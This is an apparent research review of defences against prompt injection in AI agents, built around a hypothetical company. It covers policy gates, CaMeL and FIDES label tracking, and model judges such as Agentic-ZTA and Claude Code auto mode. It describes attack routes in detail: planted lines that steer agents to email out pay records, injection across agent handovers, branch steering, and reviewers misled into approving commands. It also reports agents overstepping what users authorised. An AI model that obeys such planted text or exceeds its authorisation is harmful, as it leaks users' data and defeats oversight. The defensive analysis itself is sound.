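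These tests are in some respects easier than what a company would face. The AgentDojo rules let the agent use every non-sensitive read-only tool, so the results are weak evidence of how well rules can keep an agent away from data. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks adapted to Progent, two with fixed wording and one using an automated search, and these succeeded only slightly more often. Their test was lighter than the one in which Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tried.

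*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile text in a tool's result may cause Progent to loosen its rules when it updates them. This objection seems to concern an earlier version of Progent that lacked the solver's comparison, but it still applies to any company that automatically approves updates that loosen the rules.

### Jing's gate for shell commands

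Jing, an independent researcher, tested a gate for commands that an agent enters on a Linux computer, such as copying or deleting a file. The gate takes a structured description of the action, including its targets and the part of the disk they are in, and returns allow, ask or deny.

One test used 65 commands, of which the gate was meant to refuse 57 and allow 8. Without the gate, 25 of the 57 had a visible effect on the machine. With it, none of the 57 had any effect, and all 8 harmless commands ran. When the same commands ran under AppArmor, a control built into Linux, with a version of the same policy, 8 of the 25 still took effect. This was partly because a list of permitted folders can't stop a program from damaging a folder it is allowed to use.

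In the run without the gate, one command also emptied the experiment's results file, losing 47 rows, and the experiment recorded the command as having no effect. A gateway's log therefore has to be stored where the agent can't write to it.

Jing next checked his test cases by putting 50 faults into the gate, one at a time, and the tests caught 46. One of the four missed faults removed *su*, a command for switching to another user's account, from the list of commands that need special care. Brennick can check the tests for its password rules the same way, for instance by deleting the condition on where the link goes and confirming that at least one test fails.

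This preprint's only author wrote the commands, the rules and the faults, and he says they may share a blind spot. In a separate check on 216 commands adapted from his earlier Windows study, the gate allowed 30 that he had expected to be refused in that study. He attributes 20 of these to the way he converted the cases and 10 to a real difference, since the Windows rules protect some files by name and his gate doesn't. His results show that a gate can stop the commands its author thought of, but they don't estimate how well it would work against an attacker or with tools other than a command line.

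### What a correct gate lets through

A gate with correct rules still allows every permitted action, whatever its purpose, even if a thief has logged in as the user. Shi and colleagues exclude one such kind of attack from their tests, in which planted text leads an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. They removed two AgentDojo tasks in which the text steers the user to a different but genuine hotel, arguing that this kind of false information would mislead a person too. That is reasonable for comparing defences, but the 1.0% figure does not cover these attacks.

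Access checks on tool calls don't stop attacks that work through the assistant's answer. If an attacker edits a page so that the assistant gives a clerk the wrong bank details, the only tool call is a search the clerk is allowed to make. The clerk then sends the payment himself.

A series of permitted actions can also produce a forbidden result. If the user is allowed to take each step, a gate that checks every call separately will let an agent following planted text read the pay table and then email it out, or change the address on file and then send a reset link there. Jing's gate has this limit because it checks each command in a sequence without accounting for what the previous one changed.

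OpenAI advises testing tools in combination as well as individually. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and external communication in one agent, and Brennick's assistant has all three. Requiring approval for outgoing email only partly reduces the risk, because data the assistant has already read may leave by another permitted route.

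A gate that records earlier actions in a session can block some combinations of actions. Brennick could forbid email to outside addresses in any session that has opened a pay record. This would stop the theft, but it would also stop Tomas from confirming a delivery date with a supplier later in the same chat. A more precise rule would have to track the pay data, which requires labeling it.

Other failures come from rules nobody thought to write. Refusing by default blocks any action the rules don't mention, but it doesn't help when a rule permits more than its author realized. The agent that renewed the document-signing subscription would still be allowed to do so, because no rule required a manager's approval for renewals.

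A gate can also fail when it lacks information it needs. An earlier version of Jing's gate could not parse a command with broken syntax, so it produced an empty list of targets, found nothing to refuse, and let the command through. He changed the gate to refuse anything it can't parse. Brennick's rules likewise need to refuse calls with missing values, such as the time since the second factor.

### When a hijacked agent passes every check

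Valenzuela objects that an agent that has followed planted instructions still passes the zero-trust checks most companies use. Those checks establish who the user is, which device they are using, where the request comes from and what it is trying to reach. The agent passes them all because it is still the real agent, with a valid identity, on a trusted machine.

One proposal is to check what the agent is trying to do. Before deployment, the company lists the actions each agent needs, and an enforcement point between the agent and its tools compares every call with that list. If an agent summarizing a vendor's contract tried to post its credentials to an outside address, the call would fail this check because summarizing documents doesn't require sending data to unfamiliar addresses.

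A fixed list of allowed actions works well for an agent with a narrow job. But a single list for Brennick's assistant would include HR records, password resets and email, which cover much of what a hijacker would want. Brennick could limit each task separately, as the overlap rule does, or split the assistant in two so that the agent reading supplier documents has no access to HR records. Valenzuela describes intent as the new attack surface, but a list of actions can't test intent, so a hijacker who needs only listed actions will still get through.

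He also recommends honey tokens, which are planted items that no legitimate task would touch, such as a fake password in a shared folder. If the agent uses one, the company knows something is wrong even though every call was permitted. A careful attacker who takes only the pay table may never touch a honey token, so the tokens can help catch some hijacks sooner but do not prevent them.

### Blocked work and delay

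Strict rules can stop legitimate work. When Jing blocked the "ask" decisions along with the denials, he stopped all eight harmless commands and no additional harmful ones. All 532 "ask" decisions were for comments and other surrounding text in the command files rather than real actions. Once he removed that text before the check, the strict setting blocked nothing harmless. Brennick should look for similar causes before it concludes that a rule is too strict.

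Rose and colleagues expect an initial tuning period in which configuration mistakes cause the system to refuse requests it should allow. OpenAI adds that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight, and it wants operators to know which check blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. Progent makes refusals less disruptive by telling the agent why a call failed, so that it can try another way of doing the user's task. The agent may also find another way to the forbidden result, which is a further reason to check actions close to where they take effect.

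The delay depends on the design. Jing found that his gate's decisions didn't slow down as records accumulated, but checks of approval credentials did, because the software read the whole list of past credentials each time. A check took 1.2 milliseconds with 1,000 credentials on the list, 19 with 10,000 and 218 with 100,000, and twice as long when the software had a second list to read. With 100,000 credentials, an agent that made 50 checks would wait about 11 seconds. The problem is still hypothetical, since his own list had 13 entries. He proposes keeping the list in memory but hasn't tested this. Progent needs a model to write the first rules and to consider updating them after every tool call, which probably takes longer than any of these checks.

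The gateway and policy engine can also fail or be attacked. If either goes down, dependent work stops, and Rose and colleagues warn that one operating error could halt a whole company. Anyone who can edit the rules can gain access to any system they protect, and a thief who reads the rules learns which accounts are worth stealing. Rose and colleagues recommend running copies in several places and logging every change. Brennick must also decide in advance what happens when the engine doesn't respond. Refusing password resets for an hour would be a nuisance, but allowing them unchecked would give attackers a reason to knock the engine offline.

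## Tracking data so that untrusted text cannot choose actions

A gateway that blocks outside email once an agent has read any pay records also blocks harmless messages, because it doesn't track which data each message contains. Brennick can avoid giving any single agent all the access needed to steal data, or it can label each piece of data and block only the actions not allowed for data with those labels.

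### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had already warned against the combination that Rittenhouse and Johnson reject: private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker who uses planted text to steal data needs all three, because the agent must have access to the data and be able to send it outside the company. Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since that rate is considered a failure in web security.

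Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. In one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that send nothing out, such as a password reset.

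Because its assistant has all three, Brennick has to remove one or supervise it.

| Property removed | What Brennick changes | What planted text could still do | What employees lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads only text by approved authors | Arrive through an approved author's stolen account | Help with suppliers' emails |
| Sensitive data and systems | The assistant loses the HR tool, the reset tool and the restricted folders | Spoil an answer or send junk email | Answers about pay, and password resets |
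| Changing things and sending data out | A person approves every reset and every email to an outsider | Mislead the user | Quick resets and unattended email |

The last row is easy to get wrong because an agent can send data out without an email tool, as in EchoLeak. Willison counts web requests, images and clickable links as ways to send data out. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones the agent composed.

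A session can also move from one pair of properties to another, but only in one direction. Meta describes an agent that starts on the open web without access to internal systems, then gains that access when the software switches off its outside communication. Tomas could have the assistant read a web page about tax rules and then check pay records against it, but the assistant couldn't send email for the rest of the session.

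The rule is easy to apply, but it treats a whole session as one unit. Suppose Tomas asks the assistant to compare the staffing agency's invoice with pay records and email the result to Lena, a colleague in payroll. The task is legitimate, but it needs all three properties, so the rule requires somebody to approve the email. To send it automatically, Brennick needs a design that keeps the text of the invoice from influencing what the agent does.

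### CaMeL: a plan written before anything is read

Google DeepMind published such a design, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. A planning model sees the user's request and decides which tools to use, while a reading model handles emails, web pages and files but has no tools. CaMeL also labels the data and checks the labels before each tool call, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026).

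Suppose Tomas asks the assistant to find the delivery date in the haulage supplier's latest email and send it to Ines. An attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added a line telling any assistant to email the pay table to an outside address. The planning model writes a short program:

```
mail = find_newest_email(sender="haulage supplier")
date = ask_reader("What is the delivery date?", mail, answer_type="date")
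send_email(to=staff_address("Ines"), body=date)
```

The task then runs in five steps.

1. The planning model writes the program from Tomas's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen the email and never will.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line. It stores the email under the name *mail* and labels it with its source, an outside sender, and with the people who may read it, in this case the warehouse team.
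3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model with the question about the date. If the planted line deceives the reading model, the model can return the wrong date, but it has no tool for sending anything.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as *date* with the same labels as the email, because the answer came from it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies Brennick's rules. Ines's address came from the staff directory, and she belongs to the warehouse team, so the email goes out.

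The planted line fails because no step in the program opens the pay table, and the reading model's output cannot add one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Only the user's instruction and other trusted information determine which tool calls are possible.

Separating the two models does not protect the values that fill the plan. Suppose Tomas asks the assistant to send Brennick's price agreement to the contact named in the email, and the attacker has put his own address there. The program follows Tomas's request and sends the agreement to the attacker. To prevent this, the interpreter labels the address as coming from an outside email, and a rule for *send_email* can block any recipient with that label.

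CaMeL checks these rules one tool call at a time, while the program runs. If Brennick required an approval before every password reset, CaMeL would not detect a missing approval until the program reached the reset. Nikolaou and colleagues propose also checking the whole program before any tool runs. Their check converts the program into a map of its possible steps and searches every path for one that breaks a rule. It returns any such path to the planning model, which revises the plan. The map allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so the search will also reject some safe plans.

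### FIDES: labels that spread

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model decide one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and relies more heavily on labels. It uses information-flow control, which means labelling data by source and sensitivity and restricting what the labelled data may influence or reach. Each piece of data gets one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

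When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For data *z* made from *x* and *y*, this gives

$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

In Tomas's comparison of the invoice with pay records, the labels would be as follows.

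| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas's request | Yes | Anyone |
| The agency's invoice | No | The agency, Tomas and Lena |
| Pay records | Yes | Tomas, Lena and the HR director |
| The comparison | No | Tomas and Lena |

FIDES applies two rules before a tool call. The agent may take an action with consequences, such as a password reset, only if it decided to do so using trusted data alone. It may send a message only to people who are allowed to read everything in it. The email to Lena satisfies both rules, as long as the planning model chose to send it without having seen the invoice.

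FIDES stores the invoice and gives the planning model only a name for it. In an ordinary agent, the model would have seen the invoice, and the conversation would count as untrusted until the session ended. With FIDES, the planning model can pass the name to a tool, or ask a second model without tools to make the comparison and receive the name of the result. The planning model can also open the invoice, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and FIDES refuses actions that need a trusted decision.

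Brennick has to choose how to combine the two rules. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow a message that satisfies either one, reasoning that a decision made on trusted data reflects what the user wanted. But under that policy Tomas could send the comparison to the agency just by asking, even though the agency has no right to see pay records. If Brennick requires messages containing pay data to satisfy both rules, FIDES will block this one.

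### How the two designs differ

| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| When the planning model decides | Before any tool runs | Before each step |
| Whether it can read untrusted text | No | Yes, at the cost of later actions |
| How it handles a surprise | Only through a branch already in the program | By choosing a different next step |
| Main difficulty | The model has to foresee what the tools will return | The model has to avoid opening data unnecessarily |

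CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the user's request. FIDES also suits some tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as checking an email for a meeting request and adding the meeting to a calendar. The planning model has to learn whether the email contains a meeting request without reading the email itself. Costa and colleagues have the second model read it and answer yes or no. A company may let the planning model act on that answer because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction.

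That exception needs a limit because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities, so a planning model that keeps asking could eventually reconstruct the text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. FIDES hid the screen from the planning model, which could not work without it, so the researchers let the model see yes-or-no answers and capped the number of steps it could take.

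### Attacks on CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, ran the most recent large test. They rebuilt the AgentDojo benchmark so that a coordinating agent hands work to specialists, such as an email agent and a calendar agent. Each model faced 949 attacks under each arrangement. They wrote no rules about labels, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

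| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The separation made a very large difference for the older models. The newest ones resisted nearly all of these attacks without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much CaMeL would help them. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's 0.0% doesn't mean the model is immune, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model in a large competition.

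When each agent ran CaMeL, all the attacks that succeeded used the handover between agents. In one task, the user asked for two people to be sent feedback on their websites, and one of the sites contained an instruction to send someone a malicious link. The coordinating agent's planning model never received the site's text, but its program pasted text derived from the site into the request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model then treated that text as an instruction from its user.

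Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this route by giving each handover two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output. Brennick would need the same separation if its assistant sent invoice questions to a supplier's accounting agent, and the supplier's software would have to support it.

### The cost of CaMeL in completed work

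Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran tasks from AssetOpsBench, which simulates industrial equipment maintenance. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending CaMeL across agents lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two models.

Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program too early. Sometimes only the result of one tool call showed that the task needed another, and the program had no step for it. In other cases an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. At Brennick, Ines might ask for October's shifts and get a summary of September's.

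Full protection also requires the label rules, which Peters-Gill and colleagues left out, and these rules can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning them on halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. Their own agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without the rules, and attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. They tested only the banking tasks, but their result suggests that part of the drop comes from how CaMeL is built.

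CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a competing defence, adapted the official CaMeL code to AgentDojo and found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the input, partly because its planning model has to write a whole program.

### FIDES with and without its checks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the original AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. The checks therefore provide the security, and the hidden values mainly let the agent finish more work.

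| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same checks and 84% for an ordinary agent without them. It did worse in the travel setting because hiding untrusted text brought no benefit there and GPT-4o handled the hidden values badly. Hiding the text didn't help because many travel tools are allowed to run even after the agent has read it. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

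The result of zero successful attacks depends on accurate labels. The researchers had an advantage that a company lacks, because they marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets. They also reviewed the successes that AgentDojo had recorded and excluded some, including three against FIDES with its checks on. Some of the excluded attacks altered a text without changing what the agent did.

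Kolluri and colleagues, from the same Microsoft group, think such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of label checks. An agent without checks gets credit for every task it completes, but a real product would interrupt many of those tasks to ask a person for approval. They therefore counted approvals and found that even simple label checks reduced the number by up to 1.5 times without lowering task completion, because the agent had to ask only when an action broke a rule.

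Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, gives the planning model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced the number of approvals by up to 1.9 times. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. That saves time, but a user who misses a planted line in the email also approves every action that results from it. Most participants in the experiment on corrupted agents missed the signs of an attack.

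### Attacks that leave the plan alone

Neither design stops an attacker from deceiving the user through the text of an answer. If Tomas asks for a summary of three emails, one of them can tell the reading model to leave out the other two. The plan runs as intended, and Tomas gets a misleading summary. An attacker can mislead the clerk who asks which account to pay in the same way. FIDES normally treats a reply to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls, although Costa and colleagues note that a company can check replies too.

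Labels could still help the clerk. The harness records that the account number came from a page any employee can edit, and it could show this next to the answer or withhold the number. FIDES also allows more detailed labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data. Brennick could then require that bank details come from data only the finance team could have written, and the assistant would not use the planted page.

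Untrusted text can also determine which of the user's allowed actions the agent takes. Suppose Tomas says, "If the supplier reports a delay, cancel Thursday's loading crew." The program has two branches, and anyone who can write a convincing email about a delay can cancel the crew. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, because the plan contained both outcomes. Brennick can require approval for the cancellation, but then Tomas has to read the email himself.

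Finally, the software that tracks labels can miss a connection. Garby and colleagues found a case in which CaMeL fails to label a value as secret. Suppose a program sets a note to "high earner" and changes it only if Tomas's pay is low. If his pay is high, the program skips the change, and the note keeps its public label even though it now reveals that his pay is high. CaMeL also retries a program after a refusal, and each refusal can reveal a little about the secret that caused it. Outsiders don't write the program in CaMeL, so exploiting these gaps would probably require a dishonest user or a plan that happens to expose them.

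Garby and colleagues built their agent in a small programming language and gave a machine-checked proof that labels in it always spread correctly. The proof holds only if the initial labels are correct. FIDES has a weaker proof, which covers data the agent passes on directly but not what an observer could infer from the order of its actions.

### Label creep and the work of labelling

Combined data takes the stricter label, so labels tend to become more restrictive as a task goes on and block more legitimate work. This problem, called label creep, largely explains the ordinary agent's drop on the Slack tasks, where reading a single untrusted message blocked the agent from using the tools it needed next.

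Hiding values keeps the conversation trusted for longer, but the planning model can still expose it to untrusted data unnecessarily. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel to use, but FIDES listed all the channels anyway, and the result made the conversation untrusted. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks can't avoid this problem because they ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to refuse. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks depend on what the agent finds, compared with 5% of the office workspace tasks. Before adopting such a design, Brennick could check how many of its employees' requests over a month depend on what the agent finds.

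Someone also has to supply the labels. Costa and colleagues assume that data arrives labeled or that software can work out the labels. An email's label could list the sender and recipients as its readers, although one of them may have forwarded it. Parts of a message can need different labels, because mail servers can verify the sender's address but nobody verifies the body.

At Brennick, the copied access lists are a reasonable first guide to who may read a document, but they don't show who could have written it. A supplier's attachment may be in the same folder as the company's own policies. Brennick would have to label such files as untrusted by default, which is safe but makes label creep worse. Costa and colleagues mention raising a document's label after an injection filter passes it. They warn that this weakens the guarantee, and the adaptive attacks on such filters show why.

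For each tool, a programmer also has to write code that labels its results and a rule for when an agent may call it. In CaMeL, each tool's description must specify the exact format of its results, because the planning model writes the code that processes them before any result exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this a modest, one-time job, which is fair for a benchmark with a few dozen tools. A company that keeps adding tools from outside suppliers would have to repeat it for each new tool.

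### Use in products

The published tests of CaMeL and FIDES used simulated offices, banks and factories, and they do not show that any live product relies on either design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL suits companies that can't retrain the models they use, because it works without access to a model's internals. The paper also points out that CaMeL's plans are written in a form of Python, and that Python's flexibility makes it hard to verify in advance where data will go.

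The shipped products that Kolluri and colleagues describe, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot, rely on people to confirm consequential actions. In Visual Studio Code, for example, Copilot's chat can run read-only tools on its own, but the user has to approve the others.

A company can use the main idea without adopting either system. For a task with fixed steps, such as the one behind the "summarize this invoice" button, a programmer can write the plan once. The harness then fetches the invoice, gives it to a model with no tools, and shows Tomas the reply as plain text, without links or images.

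## Using a model to judge access requests

Brennick can't plan the steps in advance when Tomas types "sort out the agency's bill", because no rule defines what that includes. Some designers therefore add a second model that compares each request with company policy and judges whether the agent may go ahead.

Purpose is hard to write into a rule, so the invoice agent's subscription renewal could pass every check. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured a similar gap for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Developers write instructions for it in a text file, and Yan checked whether the product had a built-in control for each security rule in 481 public files. About 4% to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how close the match had to be. A setting can block a named command, but it can't enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because something has to decide what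 counts as a secret. These figures overstate the need for a model, since a programmer could write a script to check some of the remaining rules.

### Agentic-ZTA: a policy engine made of agents

In *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026), models make the whole access decision. The system keeps the zero-trust enforcement point, which holds each request, but replaces the policy engine with an agent that consults up to eight other agents.

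| Agent | What it checks | Can it refuse a request alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account, its role and its sign-in | Yes |
| Certificates | Whether the requester's digital certificate is valid | Yes |
| Threat detection | Signs of malware or an attack | Yes |
| Data access policy | Whether the rules let this requester use this resource | No |
| Device monitoring | Security updates and altered software | No |
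| Security events | Log entries that match known attacks | No |
| Activity logs | Unusual behaviour | No |
| Compliance | Regulations and security standards | No |

The policy engine agent first consults whichever of the top three agents are relevant, and a single refusal is enough to deny the request. Otherwise, it consults the relevant agents among the other five, and a fixed formula combines all the answers.

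Each agent has its own store of written rules. Software finds up to five rules closest in meaning to the request and adds them to the agent's prompt. Administrators can change decisions by editing the text of the rules. But a rule that the search misses can't affect the decision, whereas Cedar's engine applies every relevant rule. In a test with seven queries, the search ranked the right rule first six times and second once, but the store held only seven rules.

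Every agent returns a trust score *s* and its confidence *c* in that score, both between 0 and 1. The formula is an average weighted by confidence:

$$T = \frac{\sum c_i s_i}{\sum c_i}$$

The system allows the request if *T* reaches the threshold for that part of the network. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.70 for a less sensitive area and 0.85 for a more sensitive one.

Suppose Brennick used this system and Ines asked for Tomas's pay. Seven agents find nothing wrong and score the request 1. The data access policy agent finds that the rules forbid it and scores it 0. If all eight are equally confident, *T* is 7/8, or 0.875, and Ines gets the record even under the stricter threshold. The identity agent might refuse because it knows her role, but the design still lets seven favorable scores outweigh a finding that the rules forbid the request.

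Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 synthetic requests in a simulated military network of drones and sensors. Half should have been approved and half refused. The system decided 95.0% of them correctly, approving three requests it should have refused and refusing five it should have approved. Ordinary if-then rules encoding the same policies decided all 160 correctly.

That test couldn't have shown an advantage for judgement, because every refusal depended on facts a rule can check, such as a failed second factor or a missing update. Roy and colleagues argue that agents will cope better with new threats and changing policies, but none of the 160 requests tested the claim about new threats. The system also wasn't attacked, either with fixed texts or by someone adapting to its defences. Roy and colleagues list prompt injection and tampering with stored policies among the dangers they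 didn't test.

The system records each agent's reasons, the trust score and the rule it relied on, so an auditor sees more than just a refusal. This record is less useful if the same request could get a different decision each time. Roy and colleagues replayed one legitimate request in batches of up to 50, and the system approved it every time, but they did not measure repeatability across the test set.

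A decision took about 46 seconds when one of the first agents refused, and 134 seconds in a case that needed both groups, as Ines's request to see her own pay would. The if-then rules took less than a thousandth of a second. The researchers ran the model without a graphics processor, which probably explains much of the delay, and they accept that the prototype is too slow for live use.

### Drafting rules for people to approve

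A model can also write the access rule and leave the decisions to ordinary code. A person reads the draft once, Brennick tests it, and the policy engine applies it the same way every time.

There is little published evidence on how well models write access rules. Yan names Prose2Policy, which turns written access rules into code, and AutoCedar, which also formally checks the result, but gives no success rates for either. Agentic-ZTA's data access policy agent is also supposed to draft rules, but the experiment covered only access decisions. The best available measurement comes from Progent, where model-written rules that no person had reviewed stopped most attacks.

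A formal check can prove that a draft rule never sends a reset link to a new address, but only if Brennick remembered to ask for that check. The reviewer therefore needs a list of requests the rule must allow and requests it must refuse, written before the model drafts the rule.

### Flagging requests for a person

A model can only flag requests and leave the decision to somebody else. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility with phone permissions, such as whether an app may use the camera, in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* They collected 14,682 decisions from phone users and compared them with models' decisions.

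The models matched the majority's choice in up to 86% of the tasks, but agreement with some individuals was as low as 27%. When the researchers asked users to reconsider choices that differed from the model's, users preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. Groschupp and colleagues suggest letting the model decide clear cases and passing uncertain ones to the user. They measure certainty from the probabilities the model assigns to its output, which earlier work found more reliable than asking a model how sure it is. Agentic-ZTA instead relies on the agents' own statements of confidence. The phone study assumed that no app would try to trick the model.

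A cautious model raises many flags, which take up people's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on the agent's actions. The quick first stage, which errs towards blocking, objected to 8.5% of 10,000 routine actions by Anthropic employees. A slower second stage, which reviews those objections, reduced the figure to 0.4%. If a person had to answer each objection, the second stage would have cut the number of questions from 850 to 40. But in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, it also raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

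### Letting a model make the final decision

Agentic-ZTA, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review all let a model approve an action without asking anyone. Auto-review handles requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Auto-review approves about 99% of these requests.

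Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested whether such judges follow the permissions they are given. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, they presented the same operation with different evidence of permission, such as a refund by someone whose authority is still active or has been withdrawn. A judge that rejects every refund will fail half of these cases. On 160 such inputs, two of the eight judges made no mistakes, while another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. The team also used 1,215 requests from public examples for Cedar and OpenFGA, whose engines supplied the correct answers.

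| Judge | Requests it should have stopped but allowed | Legitimate requests it did not approve | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-ZTA | 3 of 80 | 5 of 80 | Synthetic requests |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 of 448 | 111 of 767 | Cedar and OpenFGA examples |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 of 448 | 10 of 767 | Cedar and OpenFGA examples |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 of 448 | 179 of 767 | Cedar and OpenFGA examples |
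| Auto mode | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | Real actions at Anthropic |
| Auto-review | 9.7% | 0.9% | Synthetic overreach and real requests at OpenAI |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the judges, but they show how much the choice of model matters. Qwen3.5-27B made only one wrong approval, which let a user open a parent folder because he owned one document inside it. For requests like these, Brennick should use Cedar instead of a model, because Cedar's decisions are correct by definition.

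Auto mode's 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorize overwriting the shared history.

People may be worse than a model at judging access requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as earlier research on warning fatigue would predict. The difference is too large to ignore, even though Anthropic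 sells the product and the testers, who weren't working on their own systems, had less to lose than an employee would.

A judge can also block an operation by giving an answer that the software can't read. In one setup, Qwen3.5-9B did this for at least 117 of 160 inputs. A count of blocked actions would have made the judge look strict, so Brennick's log should record "refused" and "no usable answer" separately.

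### How independent the judge is

Whether the second model is an independent check, as companies often describe it, depends on what it reads, which model it is, and whether the agent can send it arguments.

Auto mode's judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes web pages, files and other tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. If the agent follows instructions in a file to send passwords to an outside address, the judge doesn't see the file, but it does see the agent trying to send passwords when the user didn't ask it to. Without tool results, however, the judge can't check where a value came from, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

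This protection assumes that the user is honest. In account recovery, the user may be an attacker trying to steal the account, as in the Instagram takeovers. A model judging the request therefore needs facts from outside the chat, such as the address on file.

Agentic-ZTA's agents all run on one copy of Llama 3.1, with different prompts and policies. Roy and colleagues say that a compromised agent can block access but cannot grant it on its own. With three agents that each miss 5% of bad requests, all three would miss one in 8,000 if their errors were independent, but one in 20 if they always missed the same requests.

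Adding a different model as another judge helps only if that model judges requests well. Jing and colleagues required several judges to agree before allowing a request. Adding Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed the one wrong approval but rejected 171 legitimate requests. Adding the weaker Qwen3.5-9B instead left that approval in place and rejected 109 legitimate requests.

An agent trying to finish its task has a reason to justify its actions, and a judge that reads the justification may accept it. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's messages, as well as tool results, from the judge's input, and found that including both made the judge worse at catching overreach. Auto mode also stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, which limits retries. When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction looks like a user's request, so auto mode checks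 the instruction before passing it on.

Auto-review also uses a separate model call, and OpenAI has Codex stop after repeated refusals. But Trębacz and colleagues found cases where testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and don't expect this kind of system to give firm guarantees.

### What a judge may decide alone

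OpenAI's guide for security teams distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a review model that recommends asking a person. OpenAI writes that advisory checks "should never be the only protection" against effects that must not happen automatically.

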